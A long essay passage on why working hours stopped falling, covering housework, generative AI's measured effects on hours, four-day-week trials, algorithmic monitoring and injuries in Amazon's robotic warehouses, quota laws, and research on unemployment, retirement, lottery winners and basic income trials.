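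Competition for status would make the problem worse. If people work partly to have a better house than their neighbours, and the neighbours do the same, everyone works longer and nobody gets ahead. Anyone who cuts her hours alone falls behind. This follows from what Keynes said about relative needs, and Friedman accepts that social influences on consumption are part of the explanation. The idea is hard to test because a family that buys a bigger car to impress the neighbours makes the same purchase as one that wants the car for its own sake.

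Friedman also considers whether work became pleasant enough that people no longer wanted to escape it. Farmers and farm labourers made up nearly half of the American workforce in 1870 and make up about 1% now. More than a third of workers are professionals or managers. Much of the exhausting and dangerous labour that Wilde wanted machines to do has therefore disappeared from American working life, but the people who would once have done it work about 39 hours a week in other jobs. Friedman thinks more pleasant work explains little of why hours stopped falling, because the move from farms and factory floors to offices was well under way long before the 1970s.

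Friedman puts most weight on unequal gains. The average American became much richer, but the typical American did not keep up. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year afterwards. The average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but slipped to $20.13 by 2013. Friedman calculates that if median income grew for a full century at its 1947–2012 rate, it would reach just over three and a half times its starting level. If hourly pay had risen only that much, a person working fifteen hours a week would earn about a tenth more than a person working 47 hours did in 1930, which is much less attractive than what Keynes had in mind.

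The timing fits well, since wages and hours levelled off in the same decade. But Friedman notes that inequality has widened in nearly all the countries Keynes was writing about, so inequality alone can't easily explain why their hours differ so much. Huberman and Minns found that around 1900 Americans were already working longer than Europeans at a given level of income. In the abstract reproduced with Our World in Data's *Working Hours (Huberman And Minns, 2005)*, they write that labour power and inequality affected working time before 1913 much as they have since 1970.

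Their finding about labour power supports another explanation, that employers have a large say over hours. Most employers offer a job with its hours fixed, and a worker who would like half the job at half the pay often has to find another job. If the people in Skidelsky's surveys meant what they said, many of them work longer than they want to because nobody has offered them shorter hours. Unequal gains and employers' control over hours are connected, because workers with little bargaining power are badly placed to ask for either higher pay or shorter hours.

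### Housework

Figures for paid work leave out cooking, cleaning, washing and child care. Keynes mentioned housework only in passing, as work that rich men's wives no longer had to do and missed. Most wives still did it, and machines saved them less work than advertisers promised.

The American historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained why in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Before industrialisation, keeping house took the labour of a whole family. Men chopped the wood and took grain to the mill, and children carried water. The cast-iron stove burned less fuel, so men had less wood to chop, but women still did the cooking and now prepared more varied meals. Factory-milled flour spared men and boys the trips to the mill, while women began baking finer breads and cakes. In the twentieth century the washing machine made each load easier, but servants and laundresses were disappearing from middle-class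 homes and families began changing their clothes more often. Cowan accepted that appliances made the work less exhausting and gave many more families a decent standard of cleanliness and comfort. But she argued that much of the labour saved had been done by people other than the housewife, and that higher standards used up much of the rest.

Time-use studies partly support her. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. In 2009 the economist Valerie Ramey, who covered more of the population, estimated that working-age women's weekly housework fell by about six hours between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005, while men's rose by thirteen over the whole period. Most of the decline for women came after refrigerators and washing machines were common, when more women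 were taking paid jobs and men were doing more at home. In 2004 Michael Bittman and colleagues, using Australian time-use diaries, found that owning an appliance rarely went with less housework for women.

Employers' control cannot be the whole explanation for Keynes's error, because no employer set housewives' hours. A housewife with a new washing machine could in principle have washed the same clothes and rested in the time saved. Whether she did depended on how clean she and her neighbours thought clothes should be, and on whether anyone else in the house would do some of the ironing.

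### AI and the length of the working day

Workers and employers face Keynes's choice again with generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Researchers have measured its effect on working hours in different ways and got different results.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) links exposure to AI with longer working hours in the United States. It uses time diaries in which about 124,000 people each recorded one day in fifteen-minute steps between 2004 and 2023. It scores each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. The lost leisure was mostly time for relaxing, socialising and travelling. Hours increased most where a few employers dominated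 local hiring, which leaves workers little room to bargain. During the move to remote work in 2020, hours also rose more in jobs more exposed to AI monitoring.

An extra 3.75 hours is a surprisingly large effect for a technology that had been publicly available for a year. Exposure measures which occupations AI could affect, not which workers used it, so something else about those occupations in 2023 may explain part of the increase.

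*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven highly exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. It compares chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Recorded hours did not change, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Users did report saving time, but 85% said they had put it into other tasks, and fewer than 10% had taken more breaks or leisure. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of the technology, mostly dealing with their pupils' use of it.

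Korean workers seem to have kept more of the saved time for themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 of them in mid-2025 and asked how long they worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a forty-hour week. People who saved more time did not produce more, but they did report a bigger rise in job satisfaction. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. These are workers' own estimates, and about half of the users reported little or no saving. The Korean and Danish results may also conflict less than they seem to, because official records would not show leisure taken during working hours.

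At one American technology firm with 200 employees, people used the time AI saved them to do more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months there in 2025 observing them, and she and Aruna Ranganathan wrote up the early findings. In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye said employees took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues, sent instructions to AI tools over lunch or in the evening, and kept several tasks running at once, often without being asked. They enjoyed the momentum, but on reflection some felt busier and less able to switch off. The study shows how AI can lengthen the working day, but it covered only one firm and had no comparison group, so it can't show how often this happens.

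These findings all predate the most capable systems now in use, which can work unattended for hours. Greater capability makes it more important how the saved time is used, but does not determine how it is used. One IT worker interviewed for *AI in the Workplace* (2026) expected shorter hours only if the workload stayed at its pre-AI level. A service worker in the same study expected shorter hours and was unhappy about it, because their wages would fall too.

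### The four-day-week trials

In the four-day-week trials, employers agreed in advance that saved time would go to the staff. Most followed the 100-80-100 model, which *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes as 100% of the pay for 80% of the hours and 100% of the previous output. The largest study, published in 2025 by the sociologists Wen Fan and Juliet Schor and their colleagues, followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries for six months, alongside workers at twelve firms that kept their usual week.

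Average hours fell from 39 to just over 34, according to The Fiji Times' *How we think about the future*. Cutting a fifth would have left about 31 hours, so staff got only part of the promised day off. The Jerusalem Post reports that burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of one to five, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of zero to ten. Mental and physical health also improved. Fan told Scientific American that the researchers had wondered whether rushing to fit five days' work into four would make people feel worse, but stress fell. In an interview with Gizmodo, the researchers attributed much of the improvement to better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger sense of being able to do the job, and said that none of the gains appeared in the comparison firms.

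The organisations had chosen to take part, so they were probably the ones where shorter hours were easiest to arrange. New Atlas adds that the comparison firms were all American, that employees rated their own wellbeing and may have reported what they hoped to find, and that six months is a short time. But in a 2026 review of shorter hours at full pay, *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, nine of the eleven studies that measured mental health also found a significant improvement, and none of the studies found significant harm on any measure.

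The trials weaken the idea that people work long hours because they would not know what to do with more free time. They are less useful for judging whether people would give up income for time, because the employees kept their whole salary. A fifteen-hour week would require most workers to pass up a much larger income.

### Who decides where the time goes

Our World in Data notes that the long fall in working hours came from shorter days, fewer days a week and fewer weeks a year. Individual workers can seldom arrange any of these themselves. A free Saturday depends on an employer closing the office, a union winning the day off or a legislature requiring it. France used legislation to set a standard 35-hour week around 2000. Since the 1970s, American workers have been less successful at turning rising output into either free time or higher pay, and Jiang and colleagues find that AI is associated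 with the largest increases in hours where workers have the least bargaining power.

An American worker has the real freedom to work fifteen hours a week only if someone will hire her for those hours and she can live on the pay. Her free time can also be insecure. The Korean office worker who finishes early and reads the news has that leisure only until a manager notices and raises her targets, and Suh and Oh suggest that firms will need to change incentives if they want more output. An employer who grants a four-day week can usually take it back. In Pettit's terms, such workers have their free time at someone else's discretion, unless a contract or a law lets them contest its removal.

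A legal limit on hours restricts people who would rather work longer and earn more. It takes away an option they value if they want the money for its own sake. But if they work long hours mainly because everyone else does, the limit gives them shorter hours that none of them could have got alone.

A limit of this kind would do little for the employees Ye watched, who typed their lunchtime instructions without being told to. Nobody interfered with them, and at first they were probably doing what they wanted. But Ye also describes how extra effort becomes the expected standard. An employee who works through lunch this year because she enjoys it may be given a workload next year that requires it.

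## Robots in Amazon's warehouses

In Amazon's warehouses, robots do much of the walking and carrying that people used to do. Screens at the workstations show workers how many items they are handling an hour, and those who fall short of the pace Amazon expects can lose their jobs. The warehouses show what can happen when machines take over the heavy part of a job and software directs the rest.

According to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and more than 1.5 million employees. The fleet dates from 2012, when Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of wheeled robots that carry whole shelving units to workers. Amazon has since added robotic arms that lift and sort packages. One of them, Vulcan, has force sensors that give it a sense of touch. Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon Robotics, says the company wants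 robots to do the most physically dangerous tasks. Wilde also wanted machines to do dangerous work, but he wanted everyone to own them.

### How a picker's work changes

A picker collects the items that customers have ordered. In a conventional warehouse she walks the aisles to find them. Robert Morua, who started as a picker and is now a senior operations manager at Amazon, told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night. At a robotic site, the picker stands in one place and the shelves come to her:

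1. She scans the barcode on her badge, which logs her in and links everything she does at the station to her name.
2. A robot brings a tall shelving unit to the station, along a route chosen by software.
3. She finds the item that the system has assigned to her, scans it and puts it in a bin.
4. The bin goes to another worker for packing, and she starts on the next item.

The robots also make some of the pickers' knowledge unnecessary. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) examines another American online retailer, which it calls Sigma. Sigma's pickers used to have to know where things were in a very large building. An employee who wrote the company's training materials said that pickers could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, compared with several weeks for the older methods. A picker who can be trained in an hour is easier to replace, so she is in a weaker position to complain.

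Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 Sigma warehouses. Some warehouses used robots, some used conveyor belts, and in the others workers pulled carts by hand. Compared with workers at the cart sites, those at the robotic sites reported less control over their tasks, less varied work, less support from colleagues and more alienation. They did not report lighter physical demands, even though the robots did the hauling. Pickers who stood at a fixed station, as many of Amazon's do, reported worse conditions than those who moved around the building with their robots.

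All the warehouses belonged to one company and handled the same goods, so these differences are easier to attribute to the technology. But Kowalski did not survey the same people before and after the robots arrived, and Sigma's managers chose which sites to automate. Workers at the conveyor sites gave much the same answers as those at the robotic sites. This suggests that workers can lose control of their tasks when any machine, even a simple one, fixes where they stand and when the next item comes.

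### How software sets and monitors the pace

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how Amazon's warehouse workers see the company's monitoring of them. Cheon followed warehouse workers' online communities for two years and interviewed sixteen workers. Workers call the number of tasks they complete in an hour their "rate". According to posts in these communities, the standard for a new picker was more than 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. That is less than 18 seconds per item, or about 8.6 seconds in peak season.

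Items, shelves, bins and badges all have barcodes, so the system can time workers without a supervisor. Each scan moves the order along and records where the worker is and how long it has been since her last scan. If the gap exceeds a few minutes, the system may log it as "time off task", and she has to explain it to a manager. One worker told Cheon that more than two hours of it would get a worker fired immediately.

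The record of a worker's time is often wrong. A scanner may log her out without warning, or a conveyor may stop and leave her with nothing to do. Managers can correct the record if they believe her explanation, but they can also edit it for their own purposes. The system had recorded an hour of one worker's work as a break, and she said she was lucky to have a decent relationship with management.

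Workers also deceive the system. One picker printed the barcodes for her items and their locations so she could scan them all in one spot. Another asked a friend at the next station to scan an item for him while he was away. These tricks give workers a little control over their day, but Cheon and Erickson note that most fit management's aim of keeping measured productivity high.

Amazon has software, rather than the picker, decide which item she picks next. Its managers decide how high the picking rate should be and what happens to workers who miss it.

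Workers seem to spend most of the effort that the robots save them on picking more items. Researchers who read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers found that those at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but the targets as much higher. Some targets were two or three times as high, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Nobody has independently verified the posts.

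### Injuries at robotic and conventional sites

Those posts were supporting evidence in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a statistical study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025). They compared yearly injury records from Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres, which store goods and prepare orders, with records from its conventional ones. A working-paper version covers 141 centres between 2016 and 2020, while IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that the data included records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. The researchers classed an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work because of it, and as non-severe otherwise.

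Researchers found that Amazon warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, but 77% more non-severe ones. The non-severe injuries included sprains, strains and damage from repeated movements, and often put people on light duties.

We cannot tell from these percentages alone whether injuries rose overall, because that depends on how common each kind was to begin with. Suppose a conventional site has five severe and five non-severe injuries a year for every hundred workers. Applying the two percentages gives three severe injuries and almost nine non-severe ones, so the total rises from ten to about twelve. The total would fall only if non-severe injuries had been no more than about half as common as severe ones to begin with.

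Burtch and colleagues then tested whether a faster pace was causing some of the extra injuries. If so, sprains and strains should increase more than cuts and fractures, and the difference should be greatest at robotic sites during busy periods such as Black Friday. They found this pattern, which is hard to explain by permanent differences between the buildings. The study is still observational, since Amazon did not assign robots to sites at random, and it covers a period before the company introduced its newer robotic arms.

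Other figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor cites a union coalition's finding of 7.9 serious injuries per hundred workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites. Engadget reports that the investigative publication Reveal found a 50% higher rate at robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Much of the conflict may come from definitions. The coalition counts an injury as serious if it puts someone on light duties, while Burtch and colleagues count it as non-severe if the worker misses no work. Amazon, however, says its own data for 2022 show lower rates at robotic sites, both for all recordable injuries and for those that led to lost working time. None of these comparisons adjusts for other differences between the sites.

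Research on factories is more favourable to robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), by Rania Gihleb and colleagues, compared American local labour markets with different levels of exposure to industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per hundred workers, but also with more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems. In Germany, greater exposure reduced physically intense work and disability, and the researchers found no significant effect on mental health.

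One possible reason for the difference is that a factory robot often replaces the person doing the dangerous step, such as welding, while Amazon's mobile robots bring shelves to a worker who still has to reach, grasp and turn. If the robots bring the shelves faster, the worker has to make those movements more often. A robot that also did the picking would spare workers that strain but eliminate their jobs.

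### What Amazon knew about speed

In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the US Senate HELP Committee published *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, a report on their eighteen-month inquiry into injuries at Amazon. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also found that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers at other companies' warehouses. The second gap is wider because the industry average includes Amazon, which is large enough to raise it.

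These figures cover sites with and without robots, so they are weak evidence about robots. The inquiry's evidence about pace is more useful, because some of it comes from Amazon's own research. In 2020 the company set up Project Soteria to find out what was causing injuries. During the pandemic Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed their speed targets and had given people more time off. The Soteria team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concerns about productivity and on-time delivery.

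In 2021, a second team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a worker in one picking role could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose, and designed a way to keep workers below that limit. Amazon tested how the change would affect customers and decided against it. According to the committee, workers in that role still far exceed the limit.

The committee drew heavily on nearly 500 workers who came forward, and people with grievances were more likely to do so. The committee says it had to rely on them because Amazon produced only 285 documents, nearly half of which were training materials for first-aid staff. An Amazon spokeswoman replied, in Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims*, that the report relied on out-of-date documents and that conditions had since improved. She added that a judge in Washington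 State had rejected allegations that Amazon required people to work in an unsafe environment. Amazon also disputes that the Soteria team established a link between speed and injury, and prefers another internal team's analysis, which suggested that the injuries came from workers' own "frailty".

More recently, Amazon told reporters that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025, and its rate of injuries that caused people to miss work fell by 70%. IBTimes UK points out that these figures do not separate robotic sites from conventional ones. If the figures are accurate, Amazon's warehouses have become considerably safer, and a growing share of the remaining injuries do not cause people to miss work, which is the kind Burtch and colleagues found more often at robotic sites. However, the committee accuses Amazon of recording fewer injuries than it should, partly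 because its first-aid staff delay sending people to doctors. That would make both rates look lower than they are.

### Whether software can dominate a worker

The political theorists James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022) that management by algorithm can subject workers to domination. They wrote about drivers and food couriers who get their work through apps, but much of the argument also applies to a picker. Her employer can interfere with her work from minute to minute by assigning tasks and penalizing delay. She has no vote on the rate and may not know how the system calculates it. If she needs the wage, she has to comply. In Pettit's terms, she is subject to a power she cannot check.

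One objection is that this power belongs to the employer. On Pettit's account, only agents can dominate people, and a program that counts scans is no more an agent than a factory clock is. The history of Project Soteria supports the objection, since Amazon's leaders chose to suspend discipline for slow work and later declined to make the suspension permanent. Managers can also overrule the record of an individual's time.

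Muldoon and Raekstad can accept most of this, since they argue that a company's owners and managers use the algorithm to dominate its workers. That leaves open whether the software makes the domination worse, because an employer who can dismiss people at will already has power over them, even without scanners.

There are good reasons to think that monitoring software increases employers' domination of workers. A foreman could not time every item or remember every three-minute pause, so workers used to have some choices that no one was in a position to punish, such as when to stop and talk. Scanners let the employer detect and punish those choices. Domination comes in degrees, and an employer with power over more of a worker's choices dominates her more. Software can also make that power harder to challenge. Some of the workers Cheon interviewed did not know at first how Amazon was measuring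 them and had to find out from colleagues or internet searches.

In principle, software could reduce domination instead, because a program can apply a published rule to everyone in the same way, while a foreman may have favourites. But Amazon's workers face both an automatic record and a manager who decides whether to believe their explanation of it. The worker who was lucky to get on with her managers was like the slave with a gentle master, because she depended on their goodwill for a correct record. Removing the managers would not help, since nobody would then hear about the broken conveyor. She needs someone with a duty to correct the mistake, whether or not they like her.

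Pickers can leave Amazon, but how far this protects them depends on what other work they can find. Cheon and Erickson cite research suggesting that this kind of monitoring is particularly effective on people who lack other options. A picker with savings or another job offer is freer to refuse a punishing rate, but she can refuse it only by leaving and has no control over it while she stays.

### Laws on quotas and automated management

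Since January 2022, California's Assembly Bill 701 has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and any penalty for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. Workers who think a quota has interfered with their breaks or safety can ask for their own speed data from the previous 90 days.

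In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and denied having fixed quotas. It said it assessed individuals over a long period against the performance of their whole site. If so, the target can rise when everyone speeds up, and pickers cannot know in advance what pace they have to meet.

By the end of 2024, four states had laws requiring warehouse employers to disclose quotas, according to the Senate HELP Committee. A federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act would have applied similar rules nationwide, and Senator Markey's office (2024) says it would also have banned dangerous speed quotas. Another bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and would have made them explain how to appeal. Neither bill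 passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 does more to let workers contest automated decisions. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker or close her account. Workers can demand an explanation of important automated decisions and have the company review them. The directive also bans companies from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. But it covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as food couriers, so an ordinary warehouse employee does not qualify merely because software assigns her tasks.

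Extending the directive's rights to warehouses would help a picker whose scanner had logged her out by mistake. It would do less for one whose record was accurate but whose target was too high, because a human reviewer could confirm that she had missed the target. California's law restricts targets, but only those that interfere with breaks, toilet visits or safety rules. It also doesn't require an employer to publish its research on injuries, so a picker in the role that Project Elderwand studied could have read her quota in full without learning that Amazon's own team had recommended a lower limit.

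## People who already live without paid work

A picker who finds Amazon's quota intolerable can quit, but then she has to live without the wage. Many people already live without paid work, some of them by choice. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the unemployed, lottery winners, retirees, mothers at home, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. All four researchers work at the AI company Google DeepMind, and they wanted evidence about how people might fare if machines did most paid work.

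They conclude that people can live well without ordinary jobs, but often don't. They think this depends on whether people chose to stop working, whether something else gives them what a job used to give, and how their society treats people without jobs. They selected studies by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol, but favoured those that tracked the same people for years or used events such as factory closures. Most of this research measures wellbeing rather than freedom, but the findings about who can choose to stop work, and who can leave the person or state that supports them, are also relevant to freedom.

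### Losing a job

Economists count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for one and are looking for one. Unemployed people therefore want jobs they do not have, which makes them a poor guide to what life would be like for people who chose leisure. Unemployment lowers their life satisfaction by more than the lost income would explain, and the effect grows the longer they are out of work. But on average, employed and unemployed people report similar feelings over an ordinary day, because many people do not enjoy work and the unemployed spend more of the day on leisure.

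Unhappy or sick people may be more likely to lose their jobs, so simply comparing people with and without jobs can make a cause of job loss look like an effect. Factory closures help with this problem because everyone at the site loses their job, whatever their health. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, used Danish population records to follow 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. The men had worked full time with little or no recent unemployment. Browning and Heinesen compared them with about 630,000 observations of similar men at workplaces that were not shrinking, weighted to match the displaced men on age, education, earnings, past illness and much else.

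The displaced men's risk of dying was 84% higher in the year of the closure and 10% higher over twenty years. Chan and colleagues, who cite the later published version, give 79% and 11%. The absolute risk was small. About 0.36% of the displaced men died in the first year, compared with 0.20% of the comparison group, or roughly one extra death for every 600 displaced men. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease more than doubled. The risk of suicide was about four times as high, although that estimate rests on only 15 deaths. Deaths from cancer did not clearly increase. Stress can trigger a heart attack within months but is unlikely to cause a fatal cancer so quickly, which makes it more plausible that the closures caused the extra deaths.

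A Dutch study, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015), similarly found that sudden firm closures raised older male workers' probability of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points.

These studies measure the effect of losing a job, whether or not the man found another, so they do not show that living without work is itself deadly. They also leave out women, as well as men with looser ties to work. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so destitution is unlikely to be the main explanation there, but money still matters. In research that Chan and colleagues cite, factory closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effects of unemployment on health and suicide risk.

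### What a job gives besides pay

In 1981 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda proposed that a job has five latent benefits, which people get from it without its being designed to provide them:

- a structure for the day,
- contact with other people,
- status and identity,
- regular activity, and
- a purpose shared with others.

Jahoda thought that unemployment causes distress mainly because people lose the non-financial benefits of work. David Fryer replied in 1986 that the main cause was lack of money, which restricts what people can do and prevents them from planning for the future. If Fryer is right, an adequate income would solve most of the problem, but if Jahoda is right, people would also need something to replace the job.

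Peter Creed and Stuart Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed Australians and found some support for each. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity did not. Because they surveyed people only once, they could not tell whether losing structure made people unhappy or being unhappy made it harder for people to structure their days. European research also suggests that unemployed people see their friends as much as before, and that they drop out of clubs and outings largely because they cannot afford them.

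Unpaid work can provide some of the benefits of paid work, and people may need only a little of it. Among older adults, volunteering for even an hour a week is associated with better health and a stronger sense of purpose, and volunteering for more than two hours adds little. The benefits are greater when volunteers feel appreciated, which fits Noonan's claim that people need to be needed. Caring for relatives has more mixed effects. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who raise their grandchildren often suffer from the strain. Much of this evidence is observational, and healthier people may be more willing to volunteer.

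Work also seems to help people maintain their cognitive abilities. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different retirement policies and found that early retirement caused significant drops in cognitive ability. Later studies in the United States and Britain had similar results. These findings are relevant to whether the former sewer cleaner would lose the mental abilities that Raz's account of autonomy requires. But researchers typically measure memory and fluency, for example by asking people to recall a list of words. Someone can do worse on such a test and still be able to decide how she wants to live.

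### Retiring from unemployment

Losing a job usually changes a person's income, routine and social standing all at once. Researchers can study social standing more or less separately by looking at people who go straight from unemployment into retirement, because these people have no job before or after retiring. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) identifies 696 of them in a German survey that interviews the same households every year. All had been registered as unemployed for at least two years before they retired.

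When unemployed people retired, their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their incomes rose by only about 6%, and their days presumably changed little. About 2,100 people who retired from jobs went through a much bigger change, but their average life satisfaction stayed at around 7.2.

Hetschko and colleagues explain this by a social norm that able-bodied adults of working age should have jobs, but pensioners need not. When an unemployed man retires, he stops violating the norm without doing anything differently. After adjusting for changes in health, income and household, the researchers found that long-term unemployed men gained 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with men retiring from work. For women who had not been unemployed before, the difference was close to zero, perhaps because the norm puts less pressure on them. A wider European study that Chan and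 colleagues cite found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age, again without a significant rise in state payments.

The German result is a problem for the view that choice matters most, because many of these people had no choice. The law obliged unemployed people on means-tested benefits to retire as soon as they qualified for a public pension. On a poster about the research, Hetschko and colleagues report that life satisfaction rose even more among people whose retirement was outside their control. An imposed change can evidently make people more satisfied if it moves them into a position that others respect.

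Another possible explanation is that retirement ends any duty to look for work and accept job offers in order to keep unemployment benefits. People who had been actively looking for work gained more from retiring than those who had not, although the estimate is imprecise. If relief from these duties explains part of the increase, retirement also made people less subject to officials' power. But between 1986 and 2008 German rules allowed unemployed people aged 58 or over to draw benefits without having to accept job offers, so many people in the study were probably free of that pressure before they retired.

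The norm itself may weaken when fewer people have jobs. British research found that unemployment harmed people's wellbeing less when their partner, other adults in their household or many people in their region were also out of work. Everyone in the review lives in a society where having a job is normal for working-age adults, so their shame may not be a good guide to a world in which hardly anyone worked. It is a better guide to a world in which machines had replaced only some workers. But Browning and Heinesen found that losing a job raised mortality more where local unemployment was high.

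### Choosing to stop

Most retirees do well. In large American surveys, over 90% say they are satisfied with their lives. In a 2007 study, Mo Wang followed people through retirement. Wellbeing changed little for about 70% of them, fell at first and then recovered for about 25%, and rose steadily for about 5%, often after they left stressful or unhappy circumstances. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but the samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so some of those who fared worst may be missing.

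Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to stop working, for example by illness, a layoff or the need to care for a relative. Their wellbeing declines much as it does among the unemployed. In several countries, they report worse mental and physical health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for income, earlier job and health. The comparison is uncertain because it relies on retirees' own descriptions of their retirement as forced or chosen, and someone who is miserable may be more inclined to say she never wanted to retire.

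The effect of retirement also depends on the job. On average, people lose a little of their sense of purpose when they retire, but those who leave physically demanding jobs in which they had little control often gain a sense of purpose. Wilde wanted machines to do similar jobs, and the finding is evidence against the fear that people released from such work would have nothing to live for.

Research on mothers shows that preference has a similar effect. In one American study of mothers with and without jobs, the worst adjusted were those who were at home but wanted a job. They fared worse than mothers who worked because they needed the money but would have preferred to stay at home. It is hard to say from this whether mothers in general do better with or without a job, since that depends on the mother.

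Lottery winners are unusually free to choose whether to work, because a large prize lets them stop without relying on a pension, a partner or state benefits. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% kept working. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that people value work for more than pay. The smaller prizes are weak evidence for that. The average prize in the Swedish study, just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, would provide only about $13,000 a year for thirty years. But in one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and even the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million.

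Many lottery winners used the money to work less rather than stop. Some Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. Keynes expected everyone to have this choice, but few of the winners seem to have wanted as much leisure as he predicted.

A lottery winner may go back to the same job under the same manager, but she can now leave whenever she likes. Her employer has far less power over her because the threat of dismissal has lost much of its force, though a study of her hours or mood might show no change.

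### Cash on top of a wage

Basic income trials test a smaller version of the same change by comparing people who get the payments with a group who get little or nothing. Chan and colleagues leave these trials out of their review, partly because most participants still work and need to, and partly because the trials already get a lot of attention. The omission matters because the reviewers conclude that income alone falls well short of what people need, and warn that people who depend on redistributed money may lose control over their lives.

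OpenResearch, an American non-profit, ran one of the largest trials. According to its *Key Findings*, 1,000 low-income adults received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. The trial excluded households in publicly subsidised housing and those receiving certain disability benefits, according to the US Administration for Children and Families. The $1,000 payments raised recipients' incomes by about 40%, CBS News reported.

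*If you offer people universal basic income, they work less*, an article on the trade site Workplace Insight, reports that the recipients were 2% less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked 1.3 fewer hours a week. Much of the fall in hours was among people under 30, who were more likely to be seeking education or training, according to Truthout. The 19th (2024) reports that single parents were about four percentage points more likely to have left their jobs by the end of the trial, and describes a mother who left hers after her child was diagnosed with autism.

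Recipients who were out of work stayed out about a month longer. OpenResearch found that they were more likely to be looking for a job, but also more selective. They came to regard work as more important. OpenResearch concludes that the cash gave people more control over their working lives. A person who can wait another month can turn down a bad job, and that is a gain in real freedom whether or not the next job is better. An employer who needs staff, or a government that needs tax revenue, might still see the extra month as a drawback.

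OpenResearch acknowledges that the money could not cure chronic illness, make up for a lack of childcare or bring down the cost of housing. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) notes that the first papers did not cover long-term results or the effects on children and other household members.

A smaller German trial paid 1,200 euros a month for three years from 2021. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports that 122 people received the money, which about 140,000 private donors provided. The recipients lived alone, were aged 21 to 40, and had monthly net incomes between 1,100 and 2,600 euros. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had jobs or changed them. It found a small shift towards part-time work that could have been due to chance, and a slight rise in enrolment in education or training.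 Most people in both the recipient and comparison groups worked about 40 hours a week, according to The Brussels Times.

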